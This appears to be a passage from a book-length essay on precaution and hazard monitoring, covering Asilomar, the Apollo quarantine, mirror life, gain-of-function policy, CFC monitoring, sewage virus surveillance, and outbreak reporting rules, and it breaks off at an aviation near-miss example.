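A stopping rule works best if the researchers agree to it before they begin. A team that has spent three years on an experiment has many reasons to explain away a strange result, and its funders may have reasons too.

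### Recombinant DNA

Around 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put the experiment off.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join the genes of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk had not been demonstrated and that there was little experimental evidence either way.

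About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced the moratorium with rules. They matched containment to the estimated risk of each type of experiment and still ruled out a few types. Besides physical barriers such as sealed cabinets, they wanted biological ones, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The geneticist Roy Curtiss then developed a strain that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find in the human gut. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund much of America's medical research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines.

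The participants had agreed that protection should be strictest at the beginning, and researchers soon gathered evidence for loosening it. Infectious disease specialists at a 1977 meeting concluded that inserting foreign DNA would not make the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* capable of causing an epidemic. In 1979 a team at NIH published a direct test. The team put the genes of a mouse virus into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, by mouth and by injection, and the mice did not become infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially starting in 1979, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed little or no special approval.

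The absence of disasters in the 1970s could mean that the rules worked or that the hazard was small. Later experience favours the second explanation. If strict containment had been preventing epidemics, some should have followed once the rules loosened and experiments became far more numerous, but no known epidemic has been caused by an organism from this kind of routine work. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided the rules were unnecessary.

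He was probably right about most of the experiments, but nobody could have shown this in 1974. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the rules let research continue while scientists tested the danger. These were modest restrictions to accept for protection against a serious possible danger, even though it turned out not to be real. The evidence also covers only the experiments people did, most of which did not try to make a dangerous germ worse.

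Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building a programme to engineer pathogens, so the participants' shared concern for safety did not reliably indicate what their governments would do.

The guidelines stayed in force after the fear that prompted them had faded. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the existing guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory can study a deadly natural germ without being subject to them. The new policy would also cover natural germs and toxins, and would reduce the paperwork for low-risk work. It would apply even to research that NIH does not fund, if the institution receives any NIH money.

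However, the draft covers only research with a "known or potential risk to human health", so it would apply to the laboratory altering a fish virus in the earlier example only if the laboratory suspected a risk to people. NIH has asked for comments on such gaps. Its existing risk groups are based on the records of natural germs, which modified germs lack, and it has also asked whether these groups are still a useful starting point when researchers modify a germ.

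### Quarantine for the Moon

When Apollo 11 returned in July 1969, NASA isolated the crew until 21 days after they had left the Moon, in case they had brought back a microbe. Scientists thought life on the Moon very unlikely but could not rule it out. A National Academy of Sciences conference had recommended a quarantine in 1964, and a committee from several federal agencies oversaw the plan.

After splashdown, the astronauts had to put on sealed suits before they left the capsule. A swimmer scrubbed them with disinfectant, and a helicopter took them to an aircraft carrier, where they walked straight into a sealed trailer. The Navy and NASA moved the trailer to the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. Air pressure in the laboratory was lower than outside, so air would leak in rather than out. Technicians handled the rocks through gloves built into sealed cabinets. They also exposed mice,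 quail, fish, insects and plants to lunar dust to see whether any fell ill.

The quarantine was weakest at sea. Planners had considered lifting the closed capsule onto the ship with the astronauts inside, but NASA thought this too dangerous for the crew. The swimmer therefore had to open the hatch to pass in the suits, and cabin air escaped over the Pacific. If a microbe had a 50 per cent chance of escaping when the hatch opened and a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping from the laboratory, making the laboratory ten times safer would have barely reduced the overall risk of escape.

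The historian Dagomar Degroot found in NASA's records that the laboratory had problems as well (*Isis*, 2023). Cabinets and sterilising equipment cracked, leaked or flooded, and two dozen workers had to go into quarantine after coming into contact with lunar material. Officials knew that the system would probably fail to contain a lunar microbe, yet they reassured the public. Degroot concludes that the quarantine appeared to succeed only because there was nothing to contain.

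The three-week length of NASA's quarantine was also a guess. Many infectious diseases on Earth appear within that time, but rabies often takes a month or more. NASA ended the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971, when samples from three landings had shown no sign of life.

Neither precaution was followed by a disaster, but Asilomar led to better evidence about whether its barriers worked, because scientists deliberately tested whether the bacteria could survive and infect animals. On Apollo, the people responsible for containment worked for an agency that also had to land on the Moon by the end of the decade and bring three men home alive. When these aims conflicted, the agency understandably gave priority to the visible danger to the crew. An independent body with the power to delay the flight might have insisted on having a better way to recover the capsule ready before launch, because it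 would have been too late to devise one after splashdown.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists can make individual mirror molecules. Some of these could be good medicines because the body's enzymes, which fit normal molecules, break them down slowly.

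A living mirror bacterium is worrying because of the same property that makes mirror medicines promising. Immune systems detect and destroy invaders partly with molecules that fit the invaders' own, so a mirror bacterium might avoid much of this defence in people, animals and plants alike. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It could therefore persist in soil or water and keep infecting new hosts.

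Some of the biologists who recognized the danger of mirror bacteria had been trying to build mirror cells, and they gave up that goal. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take a large effort to make. They recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence of safety and that funders refuse to pay for such work, but that research on mirror molecules continue.

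Unlike the Asilomar scientists, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could not propose a test of the whole danger, because it would require making the bacterium they feared. Researchers can still test parts of the argument without making a mirror cell, for example by exposing ordinary immune cells to mirror proteins. If the immune cells responded strongly, the case for a ban would weaken.

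Some critics think the warning exaggerates a remote possibility. They argue that a mirror bacterium might starve, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists behind the warning reply that some nutrients have no handedness, and that a mirror bacterium able to photosynthesize would need little more than light, carbon dioxide and minerals. Studying existing organisms cannot settle this. Other critics worry that restrictions would be too broad. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror enzymes, has defended research on mirror molecules against calls to stop it.

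Much of the disagreement is therefore about which step toward a mirror cell research should stop at. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror-image proteins, would make mirror medicines much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. If the rules prohibit only the last step, researchers may complete every earlier one, and a small group could then finish the work quickly. But patients may lose useful drugs if the rules prohibit the ribosome, even though nobody might ever have built a mirror cell.

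Scientists discussed mirror life in February 2025, at a meeting to mark fifty years since Asilomar, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror cells. The United States went further in July 2026. Under a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous research and is therefore ineligible for federal money. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson calls the footnote "excellent" in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), which he wrote for a group that campaigns against risky virology.

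A funding rule in one country does not bind others. The most obvious treaty for a wider rule is the Convention on Biological Diversity. Its members adopted a decision on synthetic biology at their seventeenth conference, in Yerevan, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*. But synthetic biology covers far more than mirror organisms, so a decision on the subject is not in itself evidence that members restricted them. The United States is also not a party to the convention.

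The warning about mirror organisms came early enough that few people had much to lose from restraint, since no company sold them and no army owned any. But it was possible only because biologists could infer the danger in advance from a basic property of the organisms. Horizon scanning seldom identifies such a property.

### Experiments on dangerous germs

"Gain-of-function" research includes work that makes a germ more harmful or better at spreading. Scientists do this work to prepare vaccines and to learn which natural changes to watch for. In 2011, two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

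In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals when spread through the air. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10 of them. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case.

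A pause on research into three kinds of virus was easy to apply, but it would not have covered an unexpected danger from any other kind. In May 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, the White House announced wider rules. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reported that these put more experiments under special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. The rules were about to take effect when President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that required a new policy. In the meantime, NIH ended support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or those without adequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere.

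The policy that followed, dated 20 July 2026, largely abandons lists of germs. It covers any biological agent that can harm a person, an animal, a plant or another living thing. The government refuses to fund research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes, if it could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread, defeating a vaccine and altering which species it infects. Where one of these outcomes is merely possible, the rule depends on how likely experts think it is:

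| What experts expect before the experiment | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| A substantial risk of a dangerous outcome | No federal funding |
| A "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but less than a substantial risk | Review by an independent national body before any funding |
| An outcome that is possible but "highly unlikely" | No special review; the researchers must stop and report if it seems to have happened |

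Most of the surprises are in the last row. The fish laboratory's virus could count as a biological agent because it harms fish, and spreading to people would change which species it infects. But if experts thought such spread highly unlikely, the experiment would go ahead without the national review, as the mousepox experiment probably would have.

The policy gives no figures for "substantial" or "non-trivial", although a law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), calls the distinction between the two categories critical. Reviewers might disagree about whether a 2 per cent chance is non-trivial or highly unlikely.

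Setting the threshold by likelihood alone is also a mistake when the possible harm is very large. A one-in-1,000 chance of an epidemic that killed a million people would probably count as highly unlikely, yet the expected loss would be 1,000 lives. Matching precautions to the plausible worst case would mean lowering the threshold as the possible harm rises. The policy asks reviewers to weigh how severe the harm could be only for projects that have already passed the likelihood test.

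It deals better with unexpected experimental results. Scientists must keep reassessing their work after they receive funding. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. This stopping rule is agreed in advance and does not require anyone to have foreseen the result.

The penalties are harder to judge. A scientist or institution that fails "to recognize and report" an unanticipated danger can lose existing grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. This gives researchers a reason to examine odd results carefully. But if they find a danger, they will probably have to end the project, so they also have a reason not to run tests that might reveal one.

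Dishonest or careless declarations are easier to deter. Every scientist who applies for funding must state in writing whether the proposal is risky, and an official at the institution must certify the application. Each year, the national review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal is not risky. The auditors could spot a proposal that plainly meets the definition of risky research, but not a danger that was new to everyone.

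One important improvement in the reviewers' instructions since the mousepox experiment is that the policy tells scientists to consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones. Its definition of serious harm to society can also include an information hazard. A committee therefore has to ask what readers could do with the result, as well as whether the germ might escape. However, purely computational research is mostly exempt, so a team could design a dangerous agent on a computer without this review unless it proposed to make the agent.

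The government has to rely on scientists' judgement to catch the remaining surprises. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) asks them to weigh the risks of every experiment, whether or not it meets a definition of high-risk research.

### The cost of false alarms

Vague rules can stop useful work as well as miss dangerous work. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave the 2025 order only cautious support, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Other experts feared its broad wording would stop studies with little risk and large benefits. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), Lipsitch says agencies could still apply the 2026 policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive". Another critic thinks the policy is meant to discourage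 infectious-disease research in general.

Some of the harm may come from not knowing how to respond to the next epidemic. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that limits on carefully regulated research could weaken preparations for outbreaks. Their warning is plausible, but the harm is hard to measure because nobody can observe the vaccine that a cancelled project would have produced. The benefits of caution are equally hard to measure because prevented accidents leave no record.

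A rough calculation can still show what review might cost. In the earlier example, 8 of 5,000 projects in risky fields would lead to a dangerous discovery. If each project waits 90 days for review, the target that the American policy sets for its national body, the total delay is about 1,230 project-years. Reviewers who recognised half of the dangerous projects would stop four, or one for about every 308 project-years of delay. If a project costs $500,000 a year and the delay wastes all of that, stopping one dangerous discovery costs about $154 million.

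That would be cheap if the discovery might start a pandemic, but expensive if it would make a few people ill. The calculation probably overstates the direct waste, because scientists can do other work while they wait, but it leaves out the value of what they would have found sooner. The result also depends heavily on the reviewers' skill. If they recognised only one of the eight, the cost of stopping it would rise to about $616 million.

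Actual delays can be much longer than 90 days. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH suspended in May 2025 remain on hold until the agencies publish their guidance and set up the review body. The guidance is due within 120 days of the policy, which means by mid-November 2026. Even if the agencies meet that deadline, some projects will have waited about 18 months before their review can begin.

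A government can reduce this burden by giving each restriction an end date and paying for experiments that might justify lifting it. NIH did something close to this with the mouse-virus test in the 1970s. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, which allows restrictions to be relaxed, but it doesn't require anyone to collect the evidence for relaxing them.

### Laboratories outside the rules

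The American prohibition applies only to federally funded research. Institutions that receive no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research, including work that companies pay for, would require new legislation. Institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences must report each year on risky projects funded from other sources, so the government would at least learn of some of them.

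Abroad, the United States has influence mainly over laboratories it funds. It will no longer fund life-sciences research in countries it classifies as "of concern". This keeps American taxpayers from paying for a dangerous experiment there, but it also removes a reason for those laboratories to accept American safety conditions or show American officials their plans. In other countries, the United States may fund risky research only after judging the oversight adequate, which gives laboratories that want the money a reason to improve their safety.

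A ban can increase the danger if it moves experiments to less careful laboratories. Suppose careful laboratories would run 100 experiments, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of an escape, so the expected number of escapes is 0.01. A ban stops 80 of them, but the other 20 move to laboratories where an escape is ten times as likely. The expected number of escapes doubles to 0.02. With these figures, the ban reduces the danger only if fewer than 10 of the 100 experiments move.

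How much restricted research would move abroad depends partly on how difficult the work is. Many laboratories can alter a known virus, so if one country refuses to allow it, the work may simply happen elsewhere. A mirror bacterium would require years of work by several specialised teams, and if those few teams refuse, no one else can quickly replace them. More teams will be able to do the work as chemists make the components easier to produce, so the best time to persuade other governments to restrict it is while hardly anyone could build the organism.

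## What can monitoring catch after the discovery?

Some dangerous work will pass every review because neither the scientists nor the reviewers see the danger. If the altered fish virus escaped after such a review, the first sign might be a run of fevers near the laboratory. A doctor who knew how many fevers the town normally has could notice the increase without knowing about the virus or the vaccine project.

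Monitoring of this kind looks for effects, whatever their cause. Scientists regularly measure something, such as deaths, fish stocks or the gases in the air, and investigate when the measurements are unusual. Unlike a reviewer, they don't have to imagine the danger beforehand. But by the time they see an effect, the harm has begun, so monitoring can only limit it.

### How much time there is

Monitoring prevents a catastrophe only if this condition holds:

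time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

A government that detects a danger in a day and then argues for a year is no better off than one that takes a year to detect it and decides in a day. The time available differs greatly between the three kinds of accident:

| Kind of harm | Time until it is irreversible | What monitors could observe |
|---|---|---|
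| First-trial harm | None | Nothing in time to help |
| Misusable finding | Perhaps days, perhaps many years | Nothing until somebody prepares to use the finding, then purchases or victims |
| Delayed harm | Usually years or decades | Gradual changes in health or the environment |

Monitoring works best when harm is delayed. If the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, instruments would have recorded it briefly, but no one would have survived to read them. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best-documented example of delayed harm that monitoring can catch.

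### Chlorofluorocarbons, 1928–1987

Early refrigerators used toxic gases. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), methyl chloride leaked from some of them in the 1920s and killed people, and Frigidaire, General Motors and Du Pont looked for a safer substance. In 1928 Thomas Midgley first made CFCs, which did not burn and were hardly poisonous. In 1930 he demonstrated both properties to an audience of chemists by inhaling one of the gases and blowing out a candle with it.

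CFCs were a safety improvement by the standards of the time, and manufacturers went on to use them in aerosol cans, foams and cleaning solvents. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that the American industry was worth $8 billion by the 1960s.

Monitoring detected CFCs in the air before anyone knew they were dangerous. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFC-11, one of the most common, all the way from Britain to the Antarctic. He saw no hazard in such tiny amounts. The Conversation's *What are ozone depleting substances* describes how scientists then regarded the gases as harmless and useful for tracking how air moves between hemispheres. Lovelock's measurements were good, but concentrations near the ground did not show what the molecules would do higher up.

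In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs eventually drift up to the stratosphere, because they are so stable that almost nothing destroys them in the lower atmosphere. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a further reaction and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of them. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so its loss would cause more skin cancer and damage plants and animals.

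The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also made them dangerous in the stratosphere. The warning came from chemical reasoning, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. Scientists did not expect noticeable depletion until the middle of the twenty-first century.

Molina and Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Cosmetic and convenience aerosols made up about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976, and good substitutes existed. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, and in 1979 the European Community adopted a voluntary agreement to limit production, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. Canada and a few Nordic countries also phased out CFC aerosols, but growth in other uses offset these reductions.

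The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone above its Halley station since the 1950s. In May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone levels there had fallen by roughly a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them. Chemists later found that reactions on clouds in the extremely cold Antarctic stratosphere speed up ozone destruction. The 1974 theory was right about which chemicals were responsible, but it took monitoring to show how soon and where the worst damage would appear.

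A filter that discards improbable readings saves analysts from investigating instrument errors, but it can also remove the real anomalies they most need to see. Farman's team had an advantage because they knew their instrument and had nearly thirty years of readings from one place.

In 1987, 26 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty first required modest cuts, and its members later agreed to end production. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that full implementation would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths in the United States alone.

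The warning about CFCs came 46 years after their invention, the treaty 13 years after that, and the global production ban another 23 years later, in 2010. Governments had those 82 years only because the damage built up slowly. They acted in time to avoid severe ozone depletion worldwide, but too late to prevent the Antarctic ozone hole. CFC-12, the most widely used CFC, lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere, and the ozone layer should recover between the middle and the end of this century.

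Governments could have acted faster. Willi and colleagues modelled what would have happened if governments had started acting in 1975, using substitutes and methods that were available or nearly so. For example, manufacturers could have cut CFC-11 in aerosols by 97 per cent. They found that the ozone hole would have been smaller and would have recovered earlier. They do not call the slower response unreasonable, since many scientists still doubted the theory and nobody had credible estimates of the cost.

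In 1928, chemists already knew that CFCs were unusually stable, but nobody could have predicted the ozone hole. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions*, from its 2001 study of past hazards, suggests treating persistence itself as a warning sign. If a long-lasting chemical proves harmful, stopping production does not quickly remove it. Regulators could therefore ask for earlier and closer monitoring of such chemicals without knowing what harm to expect.

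### CFC-11 and the Montreal Protocol

Air monitoring later showed that somebody was breaking the Montreal Protocol. Countries had reported that CFC production for most uses ended by 2010. Old foams and refrigerators would keep leaking CFC-11, but its concentration should have fallen faster each year. Instead, the decline had slowed by 2013.

Scientists can infer emissions of a gas from how quickly its concentration in the air falls. CFC-11 lasts about 52 years on average, so without emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.9 per cent a year (1 / 52). If it falls by only 1.0 per cent, emissions must be replacing the other 0.9 per cent, and if it falls by only 0.4 per cent, they must be replacing 1.5 per cent. The actual estimates also allow for yearly variations in how quickly the atmosphere destroys the gas, so the estimated change in emissions is smaller than in this simple calculation.

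NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives estimates from two measuring networks with 13 remote sites between them, and separate estimates for eastern China:

| Period | Global CFC-11 emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| The elevated years, from 2014 to 2017 or 2018 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
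| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The ranges for global emissions overlap, but scientists know the change between years more precisely than the total for any one year, because an error in the gas's assumed lifetime would shift every year's estimate in the same direction. They put the increase at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 7,000.

Measurements from the remote sites showed that somebody was emitting more CFC-11, but not where. To locate the source, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and traced polluted air back from each station using wind data. Most of the change in eastern China came from Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11,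 rose and fell in a similar pattern. This pointed to new production, since old foam would not leak carbon tetrachloride.

Scientists announced the rise in CFC-11 emissions in 2018. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reports that the Chinese government then cracked down on production. By 2019, emissions were back to about their earlier level. Detecting the breach with confidence took around five years, and stopping most of it took about one. This was soon enough, because the extra CFC-11 should add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine that long-lived gases put into the atmosphere.

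Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the global fall in emissions, though the uncertainty runs from 30 to 90 per cent. Nobody has located the other sources because large regions have no suitable stations. The illegal gas probably went into insulating foam, which will leak for years. The treaty's members are now extending measurements to more regions, according to idw, a German science news service. They have reason to, since *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports another unexpected increase, this time in emissions of a chemical that replaced CFC-11 in many uses.

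Enforcement was possible partly because CFC-11 has no significant natural source, so any unexplained amount comes from people. It also lasts long enough to spread around the world, so scientists can measure it without a country's permission or access to its factories. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* lists other reasons the treaty has worked, including the manageable number of sources, profitable substitutes, financial help for poorer countries and rules that members could tighten as knowledge improved. But enforcement ultimately depended on China's willingness to close the plants.

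The scientists who detected the CFC-11 breach also knew which molecule to measure. Farman's team did not need to know about CFCs to see that ozone was disappearing, so their work is the better model for detecting a danger nobody has identified.

### Unknown viruses in sewage

Infected people shed viruses into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill. Health officials have searched sewage for poliovirus since the 1960s, and many began to look for the COVID-19 virus the same way. The usual test, PCR, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect, so laboratories must already know part of the virus's sequence.

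Metagenomic sequencing avoids this by reading a random sample of all the genetic material present. A computer can then look for any sequence whose count grows the way an epidemic does. In 2021 American scientists proposed a "Nucleic Acid Observatory" to do this. If infections double every three days, they multiply about fivefold in a week, so a new virus might account for 2, 10 and then 50 of the fragments in three successive weekly samples. The laboratory could raise the alarm without knowing what the virus was or whether anyone had made it.

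Those fragments are hard to find because most genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and most of the viruses infect bacteria or plants, as *Wastewater Metavirome Diversity* explains. Plant viruses reach sewage in food, so a vegetable coming into season might also look like an epidemic. Checking other cities would not remove this false alarm if people there ate the same vegetable.

Suppose that when 1 per cent of a city is infected, one in ten million fragments comes from the new virus, and that a laboratory needs ten such fragments to notice it:

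| Fragments read per sample | Share of the city infected at detection | Infected people in a city of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 100 |

Each row requires ten times as much sequencing as the one above it, which is the main reason the method can be expensive. If infections double every three days, each move down a row gains about ten days' warning. A laboratory that took ten days to deliver its results would cancel that gain, so faster processing may be a cheaper way to get earlier warning than more sequencing.

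Real tests have had mixed results. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* found that untargeted sequencing was not sensitive enough to track the genetic variants of human viruses. Tracking variants requires much more of a virus's genome than noticing that something is growing, so this does not rule out early warning. Schaeffer, Desdouits and colleagues (2023), in *Looking into sewage*, got better results by testing the same sample several times, but still struggled to detect viruses present in small amounts.

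The comparison study got more information by first using molecular probes to pull out the genetic material of respiratory viruses. This makes the test more sensitive but less general. Probes for human viruses would probably miss the altered fish virus unless it resembled one of those viruses. A health agency could use probes to watch for relatives of known threats and run untargeted sequencing on some of the same samples to look for anything else.

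### The duty to report an outbreak

A city that finds a new disease still has to tell the rest of the world. The International Health Regulations, which bind more than 190 countries, used to require reports of only a few named diseases. SARS exposed this weakness in 2003 because it was a new disease, and governments adopted broader rules in 2005 (Vision IAS, *International Health Regulations (IHR) Amendments*, 2025).

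The rules now depend on an event's effects. Officials ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO), even if nobody knows the cause. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it. Few other rules in international law suit an unrecognised danger so well. A government would have to report an outbreak caused by the fish virus even if nobody had heard of the laboratory.

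Even a prompt government uses up three days, and in an outbreak that doubles every three days the number of cases doubles in that time. In ten days it grows by a factor of 2^(10/3), or about ten:

| Delay | Cases, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 200 |
| 10 days | about 1,000 |
| 20 days | about 10,000 |
| 30 days | about 100,000 |

If health workers could trace the contacts of at most 1,000 patients, they would have to start within ten days. Doubling the number of health workers would give them only three more days.

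Governments have often been slower than the rules allow. The first known SARS patient fell ill in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, when the narrower rules still applied. In December 2019 the WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a notice on a local health authority's website. It asked China for information on 1 January and China replied on 3 January, although the regulations require an initial reply within 24 hours.

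South Africa was quicker to report the Omicron variant of COVID-19, telling the WHO on 24 November 2021, about two weeks after doctors had taken the earliest confirmed sample. Within days, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. A government that expects such bans has a reason to delay reporting until it is certain, which can take too long in a fast outbreak. Compensation for prompt reporting might help. So would independent evidence, because a government gains little by concealing a virus that other countries can find in the sewage of arriving aircraft.

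Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in most member states on 19 September 2025. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate funding to help countries detect and control disease, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. The South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, points out that they give the WHO no new powers. The WHO therefore still cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them. The United States rejected the amendments.

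### From warning to action

Acting on a warning often takes longer than detecting the hazard. The European Environment Agency examined 34 cases of possible hazards in two volumes, published in 2001 and 2013. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter of the second volume, describes a "decades-long delay" between warnings and action. Public health scientists warned about lead in petrol in 1925, but the industry then controlled nearly all research on it until the 1970s. Governments took more than forty years to act on what scientists were learning about smoking and lung cancer. Only five of the 34 cases describe precautionary action.

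The agency mostly chose cases that had ended badly, so they show that long delays happen but not how common they are. The delays occurred because companies profited from continuing to sell the product while most of the harm fell on other people, and because officials waited for the level of proof that scientists require before they accept a cause. Governments also paid for little research into harm. Over two decades, the European Union spent about 3 per cent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards.

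In three cases, regulators acted quickly after only four to seven people fell ill. Observant doctors raised the alarm about the drug DES and the industrial chemical vinyl chloride, which caused very rare cancers. The victims themselves raised the alarm about the pesticide DBCP, which damaged men's fertility.

Such a small number of patients could be convincing because these conditions were so rare. Suppose a hospital normally sees one case of a rare cancer every ten years. The chance of seeing four or more in a single year by coincidence is about one in 260,000. But if a disease normally affects 1,000 patients a year, the number varies by about 30 from year to year through chance alone, so four extra patients would go unnoticed. Monitoring is therefore good at finding new kinds of harm but often misses small increases in common ones. For example, lead in petrol lowered the intelligence of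 millions of children, but by too little for a doctor to notice in any single patient.

### Checking the false alarms

Acting on weaker evidence shortens the time to decide but leads to more mistakes. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 of critics' alleged examples of needless precautionary regulation and concluded that only four were genuine. In about a third, the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the others, no regulator had acted, critics had looked at only one of several risks, or reducing one risk had increased another.

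The four false alarms were a 1976 swine flu programme, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and extra maize planting in case a crop disease returned. Their costs were mainly economic, though the flu programme also caused some deaths.

Finding four mistakes among 88 cases does not show how often precautionary rules are mistaken, because critics supplied the list and it was not a sample of all regulations. Hansen and Tickner also counted a case only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least 67 per cent confidence that the feared risk did not exist. Their definition is reasonable, but it leaves out needless rules where nobody has studied the feared risk enough to rule it out. The study refutes many specific claims of overreaction. Its broader conclusion, that fear of false alarms is misplaced, is less secure because nobody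 knows how often precaution fails in less famous cases.

The swine flu programme shows how the timing condition can push governments to act early. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–1919, and one soldier died. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the vaccine doses had reached patients before the large outbreaks began. Officials therefore wanted to vaccinate the whole country before the next flu season, and President Ford approved a $135 million programme. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic followed.

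The decision looks better if judged by what officials knew. The 1957 pandemic had cost the American economy $7 billion. A $135 million programme that could prevent half of such a loss was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above about 4 per cent (135 million / 3.5 billion), without counting the lives it might save or the harm the vaccine might do. Every new flu strain known at the time had led to a major epidemic.

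One adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control and some colleagues reportedly thought distribution would then take too long. But most of the delay came from making the vaccine, which harmed nobody, and the medical risk came from the faster step of injecting it. Producing the vaccine at once and preparing local clinics to give it if needed would have saved most of the time and avoided most of the deaths. Governments facing an unexplained signal can often divide their response in this way.

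### Learning from near misses

Monitoring can begin before anyone suffers harm if people report near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA's.

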